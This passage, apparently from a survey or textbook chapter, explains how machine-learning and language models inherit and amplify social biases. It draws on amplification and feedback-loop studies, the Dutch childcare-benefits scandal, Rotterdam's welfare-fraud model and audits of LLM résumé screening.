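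Naming the dialect in the prompt made the ratings worse, which seems to contradict the earlier study. But Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, while Kondapally and colleagues named the language variety of a text. A model could have learned to describe the group favorably without learning to do the same for the dialect. In the newer study, models also rated the tweet rather than its author, so a low score for "sophistication" might partly reflect informal style. Style is a weaker explanation for low scores on traits such as intelligence.

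### Younger women and older men

Stereotypes can also combine two characteristics, and a test that examines each one separately may miss the combination. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) examines the association of women with youth. Age is useful here because, unlike intelligence or politeness, it has a true value that researchers can check. US census data showed no clear age difference between men and women in the workforce.

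In nearly 1.4 million online images and videos, women were consistently younger than men. In images of celebrities whose true ages were known, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film database IMDb and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. These images may accurately reflect whom the entertainment industry promotes, but Google's image results for occupations are harder to explain that way. Women in production and service industries were older than men in every census year examined, but in Google's images the men were older. The comparison is by industry because the census figures did not give both age and gender for individual occupations.

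The pattern was at least as strong in text. GPT-2 Large placed 3,495 kinds of people, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on a scale from female to male and another from young to old. The correlation between the two positions was 0.87, and eight other language models gave similar results. The correlation could arise because the model associates senior roles with men, so it does not show that the model associates women with younger ages than men in the same role.

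In June 2024, Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT write 34,560 résumés for people in 54 occupations, using male and female names that were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. On average, the women it invented were 1.6 years younger than the men in the same jobs, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience. When ChatGPT then scored the résumés, it gave higher marks to older applicants, especially men, although young women scored higher than young men.

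A gap of 1.6 years is small for any one résumé, but the model added it without being asked, and a user who requested a single résumé would have no reason to notice. People can pick up the association from online material too. In another part of the study, 459 Americans searched for images related to their assigned task. Those who found a picture of a woman for an occupation estimated the average age of its workers to be 5.5 years lower than those who found a picture of a man for the same occupation. If they then write about these jobs, their beliefs can enter the text that later models train on.

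### When accuracy is a defence

Accuracy is a reasonable defence of some associations that models learn. Most carpenters are men, for example, so a model that expects a carpenter to be a man has learned something true. This defence doesn't apply to the belief that women at work are younger than men, which census data contradict, or to the claim that speakers of a dialect are lazy, a judgement that no agreed measure can test.

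Researchers can compare how the models portray gender in different occupations with labour statistics. Across the 106 jobs that Chen and colleagues studied, men made up 47.3 percent of workers in the median job. In a survey that asked people how male they thought each job was, the median answer was 56.5 percent. In the chatbots' stories, the median share of men was below 20 percent for all ten models. The text in Dolma, by contrast, included too few women. Neither the text nor the chatbots' output therefore reflects the workforce accurately.

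A model could get the totals wrong but still rank the jobs correctly. Chen and colleagues tested this with Kendall's tau, which measures how often two lists put pairs of jobs in the same order. Tau is 1 if the lists agree on all pairs and 0 if they agree on half. All ten chatbots ranked the jobs closer to people's beliefs about them than to the labour statistics. For one version of Google's Gemma 2, tau was 0.72 for beliefs and 0.62 for statistics, which means that, ignoring ties, it agreed with people's beliefs on about 86 percent of pairs and with the statistics on about 81 percent.

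The difference is modest, and some of it may be due to limits in the labour statistics. For example, the survey rated "writer" and "author" separately, but the labour figures combine them and so cannot show any difference between the two. The result suggests that the models learned what people believe about jobs as well as who does them. Because beliefs and reality overlap, a model can reproduce a stereotype and still look fairly accurate.

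Even a correct statistic justifies a model's output only in certain tasks. If someone asks what share of American carpenters are women, the model should give the current figure. In a story about a carpenter, no figure determines whether the character should be a man or a woman, and a writer may prefer a woman because most carpenters are men. When a question is about a particular person, the statistic is at best a starting point, and information about that person should count for more.

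Suppose 5 percent of carpenters are women, and a letter comes from a carpenter whose first name is 99 times as common among women as among men. Before seeing the name, the odds that the writer is a woman are 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053. The name multiplies these odds by 99, to about 5.2, which is a probability of 84 percent. A model that still called the writer "he" would be wrong about most such letters, even though its estimate of the share of women among carpenters was correct.

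In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) removed gendered wording from 958 social histories in patient records at a French hospital, then had nine models guess each patient's gender on a scale that included "uncertain". Most of the models associated manual workers with men and homemakers with women, as did human annotators who judged 100 of the records. With so little information, the models' guesses may be no worse than a person's. But in another example from the paper, a model suggested a menstrual problem as a possible diagnosis even though the record stated that the patient was male. Statistics about patients in general cannot justify that answer, because the record already gave the patient's gender.

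## Amplification: when output is more skewed than the data

According to the fourth step of the argument behind the slogan, a model applied to new people reproduces a gap at roughly the size it had in the data. If the gap grows, the model has amplified the bias. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey, defines bias amplification as the difference between the bias in a model's output and the bias in its training data. Suppose 67 percent of the cooking pictures in a dataset show women. A model that labels 67 percent of similar new pictures as showing women has not amplified the bias, but it is still as biased as its data. A model that labels 84 percent of them that way has increased the share by 17 percentage points.

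### Always giving the likeliest answer

Suppose a model must label the person cooking in a picture as a man or a woman, but the picture shows only a pair of gloved hands. From its training, the model correctly assigns a 67 percent probability to "woman". If it always chooses the most likely label, it will label every such picture "woman", compared with 67 percent in the data. If it instead chooses labels at random in proportion to their probabilities, about 67 percent will be "woman", as in the data.

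Developers have good reason to prefer the most likely answer, because it is right 67 percent of the time, whereas picking answers at random in proportion to their probabilities is right only 56 percent of the time (0.67² + 0.33²). This kind of amplification arises when the model turns a probability into a single answer, so it can occur even when the model's probabilities are correct.

Most pictures contain more clues to the cook's gender than gloved hands do. If the model recognised the gender in half the pictures, 67 percent of which showed women, and guessed "woman" in all the others, it would label 0.5 × 67 + 0.5 × 100, or 83.5 percent, of the cooks as women. Amplification increases with the share of pictures in which the model has to guess.

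### The first measurements

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, proposed the first measure of amplification. For each activity, they took the gender that appeared more often in the training data and calculated

amplification = its share in the model's output − its share in the training data,

then averaged the result over all activities. One of their models labelled photographs with an activity and the people and objects involved. Women made up 67 percent of the people cooking in the training data and 84 percent in the model's output. That is almost exactly the figure in the half-and-half example, although the match may be a coincidence, because the real model chose the activity and the person together.

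Cooking was an extreme case. Amplification averaged 5 percentage points over 212 activities, and fewer than half of the activities showed any. The average was higher, at 7.2 points, for activities where one gender appeared in at least 70 percent of the training pictures. A second model, which recognised objects such as forks and snowboards, averaged 3.6 points.

The researchers then forced the first model to keep the gender ratio for each activity close to the one in the training data. This reduced average amplification on test pictures from 4.2 to 2.5 points, while accuracy fell only from 24.14 to 24.01 percent. Many of the answers that changed must have been nearly tied with the alternatives, which fits the explanation that the model was guessing.

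*Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) identifies two faults in this measure. It doesn't distinguish a model that predicts "woman" because it has recognised cooking from one that predicts "cooking" because it has recognised a woman. It also ignores how common each group is overall. If 70 percent of the people in a dataset are men, an activity with 60 percent men has a higher share of women than the dataset as a whole, but the measure treats it as biased towards men. The paper proposes a replacement that addresses both faults. Researchers have since proposed other measures, and *DPA* (2024) argues that none of the earlier ones could distinguish amplification from reduction of bias, in a given direction, when the dataset was balanced.

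### When a model amplifies

The causes of amplification are hard to find in photographs of people, because nobody controls how gender and activity go together. In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (2022), Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues built an artificial version of the problem. They divided the objects in a standard collection of small pictures into two classes at random, then inverted some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion stood in for group membership. In one setting, they inverted 20 percent of the first class and 80 percent of the second, so inversion was a useful but unreliable clue to the class.

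Models amplified the link between class and group in most partly biased datasets. They did not when there was no link to amplify, or when the link was already perfect. Three other conditions mattered:

- **Size.** Amplification was lowest in medium-sized models and higher in both smaller and larger ones. The researchers suggest that a small model has to rely on whatever is easiest to detect, which here was inversion, while a large one can detect both class and group and uses the group to become more confident.
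- **Length of training.** Amplification was strongest early on, when the models had learned to spot inverted pictures but not yet the objects in them. It then declined, with a slight rise near the end.
- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training pictures meant less amplification. Very small datasets also produced little, probably because the models memorised individual pictures and never learned the general link.

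To test the explanation for the early peak, Hall and colleagues swapped class and group, so that the models classified pictures as inverted or not, and the object became the group. Early in training, the link between class and group was now weaker in the models' predictions than in the data. In another experiment, the researchers blended a picture showing the class with one showing the group and varied which was more visible. Amplification appeared when the group was easier to see than the class.

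This also applies to photographs of people. In a hospital photograph, a person's gender is often clearer than whether they are a doctor or a nurse, so a model may rely on gender to predict their job. But the experiments used only two classes and two artificial groups, and the exact effect of size or training time may differ in other models.

### Stable Diffusion and the wording of prompts

The strongest challenge to reports of amplification comes from Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*. They studied Stable Diffusion, which produces pictures from written descriptions and learned from a public collection of captioned images. For 62 occupations, they generated 500 pictures from each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of a/an [OCCUPATION]". They compared these with training pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation,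 using

amplification = |women's share of generated pictures − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|.

The average amplification was 12.57 percentage points, much more than in the labelled photographs. But the prompts never mentioned gender, while 59.5 percent of the captions did. People tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. Captions mentioned it for 68 percent of female mechanics but 30 percent of male ones. The full set of captions therefore includes many female mechanics whose gender is stated, unlike in the prompt "a mechanic".

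Seshadri and colleagues illustrate the effect with training pictures of engineers. Women appear in 40 percent of the pictures whose captions state a gender and 10 percent of those whose captions don't. If the two kinds of caption are equally common, women appear in 25 percent of the pictures overall. A model that generates women 10 percent of the time when prompted with "an engineer" matches the training pictures whose captions don't state a gender, but it seems to make the imbalance much worse when compared with the overall figure.

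The researchers made the comparison fairer in several steps:

| Training pictures and prompts compared | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions naming the occupation, standard prompts | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

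The last row understates amplification because some captions state a gender, and the model's output matched the stated gender 98 percent of the time. For captions that didn't mention gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better estimate of what remains when the wording is identical. With the standard prompts, the remaining amplification also depended heavily on wording. After the fourth step, it was 1.11 points for prompts that began "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 points for those that began "A portrait photo of".

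Most, but not all, of the apparent amplification therefore came from the comparison. Thaler and colleagues' figures for the OLMo base model are open to a similar objection, because the researchers compared completions of short neutral openings with every kind of sentence that mentioned a job.

The choice of baseline can change the verdict even when the output stays the same. In this table, the model draws women in 10 percent of its pictures of engineers, and the workforce figure is invented:

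| Baseline | Women's share | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures of engineers | 25% | Amplified by 15 points |
| Training pictures with captions like the prompt | 10% | No amplification |
| Working engineers | 16% | Amplified by 6 points |

The second row is the right one for judging whether training exaggerated a pattern, but it is less relevant to someone who asks for an engineer and nearly always gets a man. Short prompts are normal, so the mismatch with the captions affects real users. Seshadri and colleagues suggest rewriting training captions to resemble the prompts people write.

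### Training on a model's own output

When one model's output becomes training data for the next, even slight amplification can build up. The same can happen when police patrols supply the data for new forecasts. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) works out when this buildup stays under control.

Suppose every round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the current model, and each model's output is more skewed than its training data by an amount δ. Let x be the extra skew that has accumulated in the data, compared with purely human labels. The human examples add none, so in the long run

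x = [k / (m + k)] × (x + δ),

which gives x = kδ/m. The model adds another δ, so its output ends up more skewed than the human labels by

x + δ = [(m + k) / m] × δ.

Taori and Hashimoto prove that this is an upper limit, provided the model stays within the same δ of its training data no matter how skewed or large the dataset becomes. If δ is 2 points and models label half the new examples, the total cannot exceed 4 points. If they label 80 percent, the limit is 10 points, and if they label all of them, there is no limit.

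Their experiments show that the growth in bias depends heavily on δ. One used a collection in which half of the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which models labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, the share that the model classified as dogs had risen by only 0.8 points. Another used the same activity photographs as Zhao and colleagues and looked at activities in which about 70 percent of the people were women. The first model already predicted "woman" 90 percent of the time, so δ was 20 points. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97 percent when models labelled 80 percent of the new pictures, and 95 percent when they labelled half. Activities with a male majority also became more male.

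The dog classifier was stable even though it always gave the most likely answer, possibly because models that fit their training data very closely can behave as if they were picking at random. For example, a model that copies the label of the most similar training picture would label unclear pictures of cooks "woman" about 67 percent of the time, because that is how often the nearest picture has that label.

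Text generation involves an explicit choice between picking at random and looking for the likeliest answer. Taori and Hashimoto had a small version of GPT-2 complete sentences, with the model writing 80 percent of the new examples in each round. They counted quotation marks, which were a sign of repetitive text in this experiment. With a method close to random picking, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 per completion over 13 rounds. With a method that searches for the likeliest continuation, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the predicted limit. The researchers had estimated δ from the first model alone, and later models were not guaranteed to stay within it.

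### Losing a group altogether

Random sampling keeps a group's share steady on average, but a small group can still vanish by chance. If 1 percent of the people in a model's output belong to a group, a sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of including none of them. A model trained only on that sample has no examples of the group to learn from. Researchers call this gradual loss of rare cases *model collapse*.

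Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained sequences of image generators and classifiers, each on the output of its predecessor. With a dataset of celebrity faces, the smaller group's share of the generated images eventually fell to zero. But the direction of the drift was hard to predict. With a dataset of coloured handwritten digits, the images all came to look like an 8, while the groups, defined by colour, stayed roughly equal in size. With another dataset, balanced by race and gender, the groups stayed balanced but the image quality deteriorated.

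When classifiers were trained only on labels from other classifiers, accuracy on two sets of digits fell by 10 to 15 percentage points over 40 generations, and the gap between the groups' error rates widened. A developer might not notice, because each new classifier appeared nearly 100 percent accurate when judged against the previous classifier's labels, with no difference in error rates between the groups.

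The decline was much slower when half of each training set was real data, as expected from the formula. But real data can drift too. If people whom a model serves badly stop using it, they also stop contributing data, an effect that Wyllie and colleagues included in their simulation. Even without this drift, human data can only pull a model back towards the bias that people already had.

### Five rounds of synthetic biographies

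Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar experiment with a language model. They trained a small version of Qwen2.5 on 27,752 human-written biographies, split equally among 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies, and the researchers trained it on those and repeated the cycle five times. In the main version, each new text kept the first 30 tokens (words or parts of words) of a real biography, so the model wrote only about half of it.

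The bias test had the model choose between two related professions for each of a separate set of real biographies, and compared how often it was right for men and for women. The gap score, which is higher when these rates differ more, rose from 13.18 after training on human text to 19.38 after the fifth round. The gap widened in women's favour for nurses and in men's favour for professors.

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the model's general ability does, but their results are less clear than that conclusion implies. The gap score rose to 15.84 in the first round, while the score on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. The gap score then stayed level for two rounds and jumped to 20.37 only in the fourth, by which time the knowledge score had fallen from 42 to 34 percent. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap score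 peaked at 18.82 in the second round and was back down to 13.45 by the fifth. By then the model did no better on the knowledge test than random guessing among four answers.

A different version of the experiment provides better evidence. The latest model still wrote the biographies, but the researchers trained a fresh copy on them each time, so damage could pass between rounds only through the text. The knowledge score stayed within about five points of its starting value, yet the gap score ended at 17.92 or 18.90, depending on how the model wrote the texts. Most of the increase came in the first round, which looks more like a single step of amplification than a runaway loop, at least over five rounds in one small model.

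### How users pick up a model's bias

New human data slow these loops only if the people who produce them have not absorbed the model's bias. Glickman and Sharot ran experiments with 1,401 participants to test whether users absorb this bias (*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, 2024).

In the main experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were sadder, but the participants said "more sad" 53 percent of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labeled arrays "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

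The researchers traced this jump to noise in the answers, only 63 percent of which were correct. When they retrained the classifier on correct labels, switching just a few so that 53 percent were "sad", its bias stayed at 3 points. When they used random labels with the same slight tilt, nothing in the faces could help predict the label, and the classifier called every array sad, as in the cooking example but with 53 percent instead of 67.

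Another 50 people then did the task with the biased classifier. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's, and could change their mind. Glickman and Sharot found that people had learned the bias and were applying it to new faces in their first answers, before they saw the classifier's. The share of "more sad" first answers rose from 49.9 percent before the interaction to an average of 56.3 percent during it, and to 61.4 percent in the last block of trials.

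For comparison, the researchers replaced the classifier with people who had studied the first group's answers. These people's answers showed no statistically significant increase in bias over the first group's, and participants who worked with them did not become more biased. The difference arose partly because the classifier was more biased and partly because participants were more willing to follow what they believed was a machine. They changed their answer in 33 percent of disagreements with the classifier, but in only 17 percent when they believed the same classifier was a person.

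The same kind of learning can make people more accurate. When people judged the direction of moving dots, working with an accurate program reduced the errors in their own estimates, while working with a program that exaggerated movement to the right made their estimates more biased in that direction. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but the two effects were equally large.

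These experiments followed a bias from people to a model and then to other people. In the design described, nobody trained a second model on the second group's answers, so the results do not directly test the "snowball effect" that Glickman and Sharot describe, though it is a reasonable prediction.

They also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used product. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced White men 85 percent of the time, although men of all races make up only 44.3 percent of American financial managers. In an experiment, 100 people repeatedly chose which of six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, was most likely to be a financial manager's. They picked the White man 32 percent of the time at first, about twice the rate expected by chance, and significantly more often after seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures. Looking at abstract patterns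 instead had no such effect. The comparison with the workforce can't show whether Stable Diffusion amplified the bias in its training data or only inherited it, but its pictures could influence viewers in either case.

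## From skewed predictions to unequal treatment

When officials act on everyone above a cut-off score, they may investigate one person but not another with almost the same score. A small difference in scores between groups can likewise become a large difference in treatment.

Suppose group A's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and officials investigate everyone who scores at least two standard deviations above A's average. (The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread.) They will investigate 2.3 percent of group A. If biased data raise every score in group B by half a standard deviation, the cut-off is only 1.5 standard deviations above B's average, and officials will investigate 6.7 percent of B. The two bell curves still overlap by 80 percent, but members of B are nearly three times as likely to be investigated. If B makes up a fifth of the population,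 42 percent of the people investigated will belong to B.

| Cut-off (standard deviations above A's average) | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 69.1% | 1.4 | 19.1 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 1.9 | 15.0 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.5 |

As the cut-off rises, the ratio grows and the gap in percentage points shrinks. A critic who quotes the ratio and an agency that quotes the gap can both be right about the same system. Neither number can be used to tell whether the scores are wrong, because a real difference in risk produces the same ratio and gap as a false one.

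### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance and works out the exact amount later, so some parents have to return money. During the 2010s it wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that left families in debt and forced some out of their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. A machine-learning model was one of several causes, as Amnesty International recounts in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021).

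The office introduced this "risk classification model" in 2013. The Dutch data protection authority describes it in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications, using several dozen features such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. Every month it scored the applications from 0 to 1, and staff checked the 100 with the highest scores. Staff could not see why the model had picked a case. Being selected could delay a family's payments, and the office often asked the family for documents.

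One feature was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The tax office says the model used it from the start, and surviving records confirm its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The office then dropped it because it no longer improved the predictions. The model's designers had chosen to include this feature, but its weight was set in training. An incorrect application isn't necessarily fraudulent, and if earlier checks had focused on immigrants, more of their mistakes would have been recorded. Without the original training examples, outsiders can't tell how much of the skew came from the data.

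The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights compared how often the office selected people of foreign and of Dutch descent among those receiving the benefit. The institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, published these ratios in *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*

| What happened to the parent | Ratio in 2014 | Ratio in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The model selected them for a check | 8.39 | 5.74 |
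| A "high benefit, high risk" rule selected them | 5.60 | 3.52 |
| A team hunting organised fraud investigated them | 16.10 | Programme ended |
| The office labelled them as acting with intent or gross negligence | 6.99 | 5.08 |

A strict cut-off can produce a ratio as large as the model's from a fairly modest shift in scores between groups. If the model picked one in 1,000 applicants of Dutch descent, and scores in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, a shift of 0.7 standard deviations would be enough. The rule about high benefits did not refer to origin, yet its ratio was 5.60. Poorer parents have a larger share of their childcare costs covered, up to 96 percent, so such a rule selects more of them. The fraud team's ratio was almost twice the model's. These figures do not account for how often each group's applications contained mistakes, so they measure the disparity but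 not how much of it was unjustified.

Most of what ruined families came after selection, from rules that people had written. If a signature was missing or a parent paid their own contribution late, the office could reclaim all the benefit it had paid. If someone it labelled a fraudster then owed more than €3,000, it automatically added a finding of intent or gross negligence, which nobody verified and which ruled out repayment in instalments. The €3,000 threshold was a second cut-off, and it hit poorer parents hardest because they had received the most money. The office also had to show that its fraud detection recovered enough to cover its cost. According to NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov't was "blind to the people"* (2024), a parliamentary inquiry found that the country's highest administrative court had approved the all-or-nothing approach for years.

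Officials themselves made matters worse. After an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. They also refused to tell parents what was wrong with their paperwork. In July 2017 the tax service assured the data protection authority that it did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. The director of benefits corrected this statement almost two years later.

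The harsh policy dates from 2011, two years before the model. If the model supplied 100 cases a month until the office retired it in 2019, it selected roughly 7,000 applications. By mid-2021, 42,000 people had come forward as victims, which suggests that the model picked out a minority of them, though the number of victims is itself in dispute. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to sources who spoke to the newspaper NRC. Legal consequences continue despite this dispute, and on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) raised the ruling in parliament in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

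### Rotterdam's welfare model

Since 2017, Rotterdam had used a model to decide which of its 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for breaking the rules. Unlike the tax office, the city gave journalists the model itself. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes what they found in the model file and in the training data, which the city had accidentally released inside a set of charts.

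The model combined 500 decision trees, each a series of up to nine questions about a person. Its 315 features included age, sex, neighbourhood, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city ranked everyone by score and referred people in the top tenth, about 1,000 a year on average. Some had to produce bank statements. Investigators visited others at home, reportedly counting toothbrushes to see who lived there.

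The training data were records of people the city had investigated. It had chosen some at random, some because of anonymous tips, and some in sweeps of a particular group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the data had broken a rule, compared with 21 percent of a random sample. Choosing people in these ways creates a problem of selective labels. Suppose investigators find violations by 60 percent of the people chosen because of tips and 30 percent of those chosen in sweeps. If 80 percent of the women in the data came from tips and 80 percent of the men from sweeps, the recorded rates would be 54 percent for women and 36 percent for men, even if men and women chosen by the same method broke the rules equally often. Braun and colleagues could not establish which groups this distortion affected in practice.

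The data also included only 52 people under 27, or 0.4 percent, although this age group made up about 7 percent of recipients. Age was still by far the most important feature, and the model gave younger people higher suspicion scores based on very little data about them.

To isolate the effect of a feature, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed that feature for everyone in each copy, and compared the scores. Changing only sex raised the average score by almost 0.02 for women, on a scale from 0 to 1, yet women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score in the top tenth. People with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score in the top tenth as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be in the top tenth as a single Dutch man.

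The city withheld the labels, so Braun and colleagues could not check whether these groups broke the rules more often. But the model performed poorly overall. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it only 50 percent better than picking people at random. If random checks find a violation in 21 percent of cases, the model would find one in about 32 percent, and about two-thirds of the people it flagged would have done nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports (2023), which led the investigation of the model, describes Imane, a Moroccan-born mother of two whose health suffered under repeated investigations that found no wrongdoing.

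Some of this came from the choices of the designers, who could have left out language and appearance, rather than from the records. The designers had also written a test for whether groups were over-represented among high scorers, but the city confirmed that it never ran the test. Rotterdam changed the features four times before suspending the model in 2021, after other internal checks found bias that it could not remove. It later acknowledged that language was an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background.

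### Language models as recruiters

Employers have begun to use language models to screen job applicants. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a professional body's estimate that about one organisation in four uses automation or AI in hiring. Researchers audit these models with paired applications, as in the admissions experiment, but usually change only the name.

Studies of human employers provide a benchmark. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that applicants with distinctively white names received 50 percent more callbacks than applicants with distinctively Black names. A later experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, with about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies, found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

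In a 2024 audit of language models, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan used three embedding models to rank more than 500 résumés by how closely they matched job descriptions. White-associated names did significantly better in 85.1 percent of tests, and women's names in 11.1 percent. These percentages measure how often a group did better, not how much better it did.

In 2025 Jiafu An and co-authors had five chatbot models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, score about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models gave women higher scores than equally qualified men but marked down Black men. At a plausible cut-off score, the differences would change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

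The broadest recent audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), covers 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. The researchers created four pairs of candidates, each with one white-named and one Black-named candidate, for each of 6,006 entry-level job advertisements. They asked the models to answer yes or no to inviting each candidate to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, gave both candidates the same answer in 94 percent of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the white-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named one in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points, which is somewhat larger than the human benchmark.

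None of the other 13 models significantly favoured white names. Nine of them favoured Black names, by between 0.37 and 3.01 points, and the rest showed no clear gap. The results for sex were similar:

| Audit | Task | By sex | By race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | Rank by match with the job | Mostly favoured men | Mostly favoured white names |
| An and co-authors | Give a score | Favoured women | Marked down Black men |
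| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Invite or reject | Favoured men by 1.92 points | Favoured white names by 2.12 points |
| Gao and colleagues, later models | Invite or reject | Favoured women by up to 5.80 points, or no clear gap | Favoured Black names by up to 3.01 points, or no clear gap |

These audits do not all point the same way, as they should if models simply inherited prejudice from their training text. GPT-3.5 Turbo fits that account when it decides whom to invite. But it favoured women in the audit by An and co-authors, which may have used a different version, so the direction of the bias may depend on the question as well as the model. The later models fit the account badly. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training pushed them past equality, and that more recent methods may be moving them back, since GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap on either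 measure. The OLMo studies make this plausible, because post-training raised the share of women in a model's stories. It remains a conjecture for these models, because Gao and colleagues' audit included only one model from 2023, did not compare stages of the same model, and used a single prompt.

The newer results also do not show that the historical bias has gone. The audits vary only the name, an overt signal of the kind that developers train models to handle carefully. In the dialect experiments, such training left the prejudice against African American English largely intact, so a Black applicant could gain slightly from a name but lose more from a cover letter in that dialect. A screening model that ignores names will still pass on any inequality in who got the degrees and jobs listed on the résumé.

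### The people who read the scores

Organisations often defend a model by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. The protection this gives depends on how that person uses the score, and the evidence is mixed.

Sometimes people follow the model closely. In 2025, Wilson and co-authors asked 528 people to choose job candidates with help from a simulated AI. With no AI or an unbiased one, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations up to 90 percent of the time. They were not choosing real colleagues, which may have made them more willing to agree with the AI.

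Other decision-makers ignore the predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large trial that randomly gave some employment caseworkers a tool recommending the best programme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. When staff ignore a tool in this way, it has little effect on jobseekers, whether its scores are biased or accurate.

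Selective overrides are the hardest to assess. A Kentucky law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Alex Albright found that judges overrode the default more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants with the same moderate score, so their discretion added a disparity that the scores did not contain.

Call workers in Allegheny County, who use the child-welfare tool described earlier, did the opposite. De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Chouldechova reported in 2020 that when a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores, workers were less likely to follow those scores than correct ones, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and co-authors estimated in 2022 that following the tool alone would have meant investigating Black children at a rate 20 percentage points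 higher than white children. The workers' decisions reduced the gap to nine points.

Allegheny's workers had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. The Dutch officials saw only that the model had selected a case. With no explanation for the selection and no independent information, they had little basis for disagreeing with it.

### What the model replaces

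A biased model may still be better than the alternative, so showing that it is biased does not settle whether to use it. Liu and colleagues use the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for what an organisation would do without the model. This may be a judge's discretion or a crude rule, such as the Dutch office's rule about high benefits.

Some comparisons favour the model. The Dutch fraud team's choices were more lopsided than the model's, and several recent language models show a smaller racial gap in callbacks than American employers do. Simulations of bail decisions suggest that a model could detain fewer people while narrowing racial disparities. But these comparisons are of predictions or selection rates, and an organisation that adopts a model may not get the simulated result. New Jersey detained far fewer people before trial after it introduced risk scores, but Liu and colleagues caution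 that such tools often arrive with other reforms, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

In other comparisons, people did better than models. Call workers in Allegheny County narrowed a gap that their tool would have produced. In mortgage lending, Andreas Fuster and co-authors found that machine learning predicted default more accurately than older statistical methods but widened the differences between racial groups, because some groups gained more than others from the better predictions.

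A model also repeats the same errors wherever it is used, whereas human errors vary. If ten employers each turn down a different random 10 percent of good applicants, almost nobody will be rejected by all ten. If all ten rely on the same model, they may all reject the same 10 percent. Gao and colleagues write that virtually all of the 500 largest American companies use screening software from one supplier, Workday, though they may configure it differently. A modest bias in a shared model could therefore harm some people more than a larger bias that varies between employers. However, a shared model is easier to test than thousands of recruiters, if its owner allows testing.

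### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

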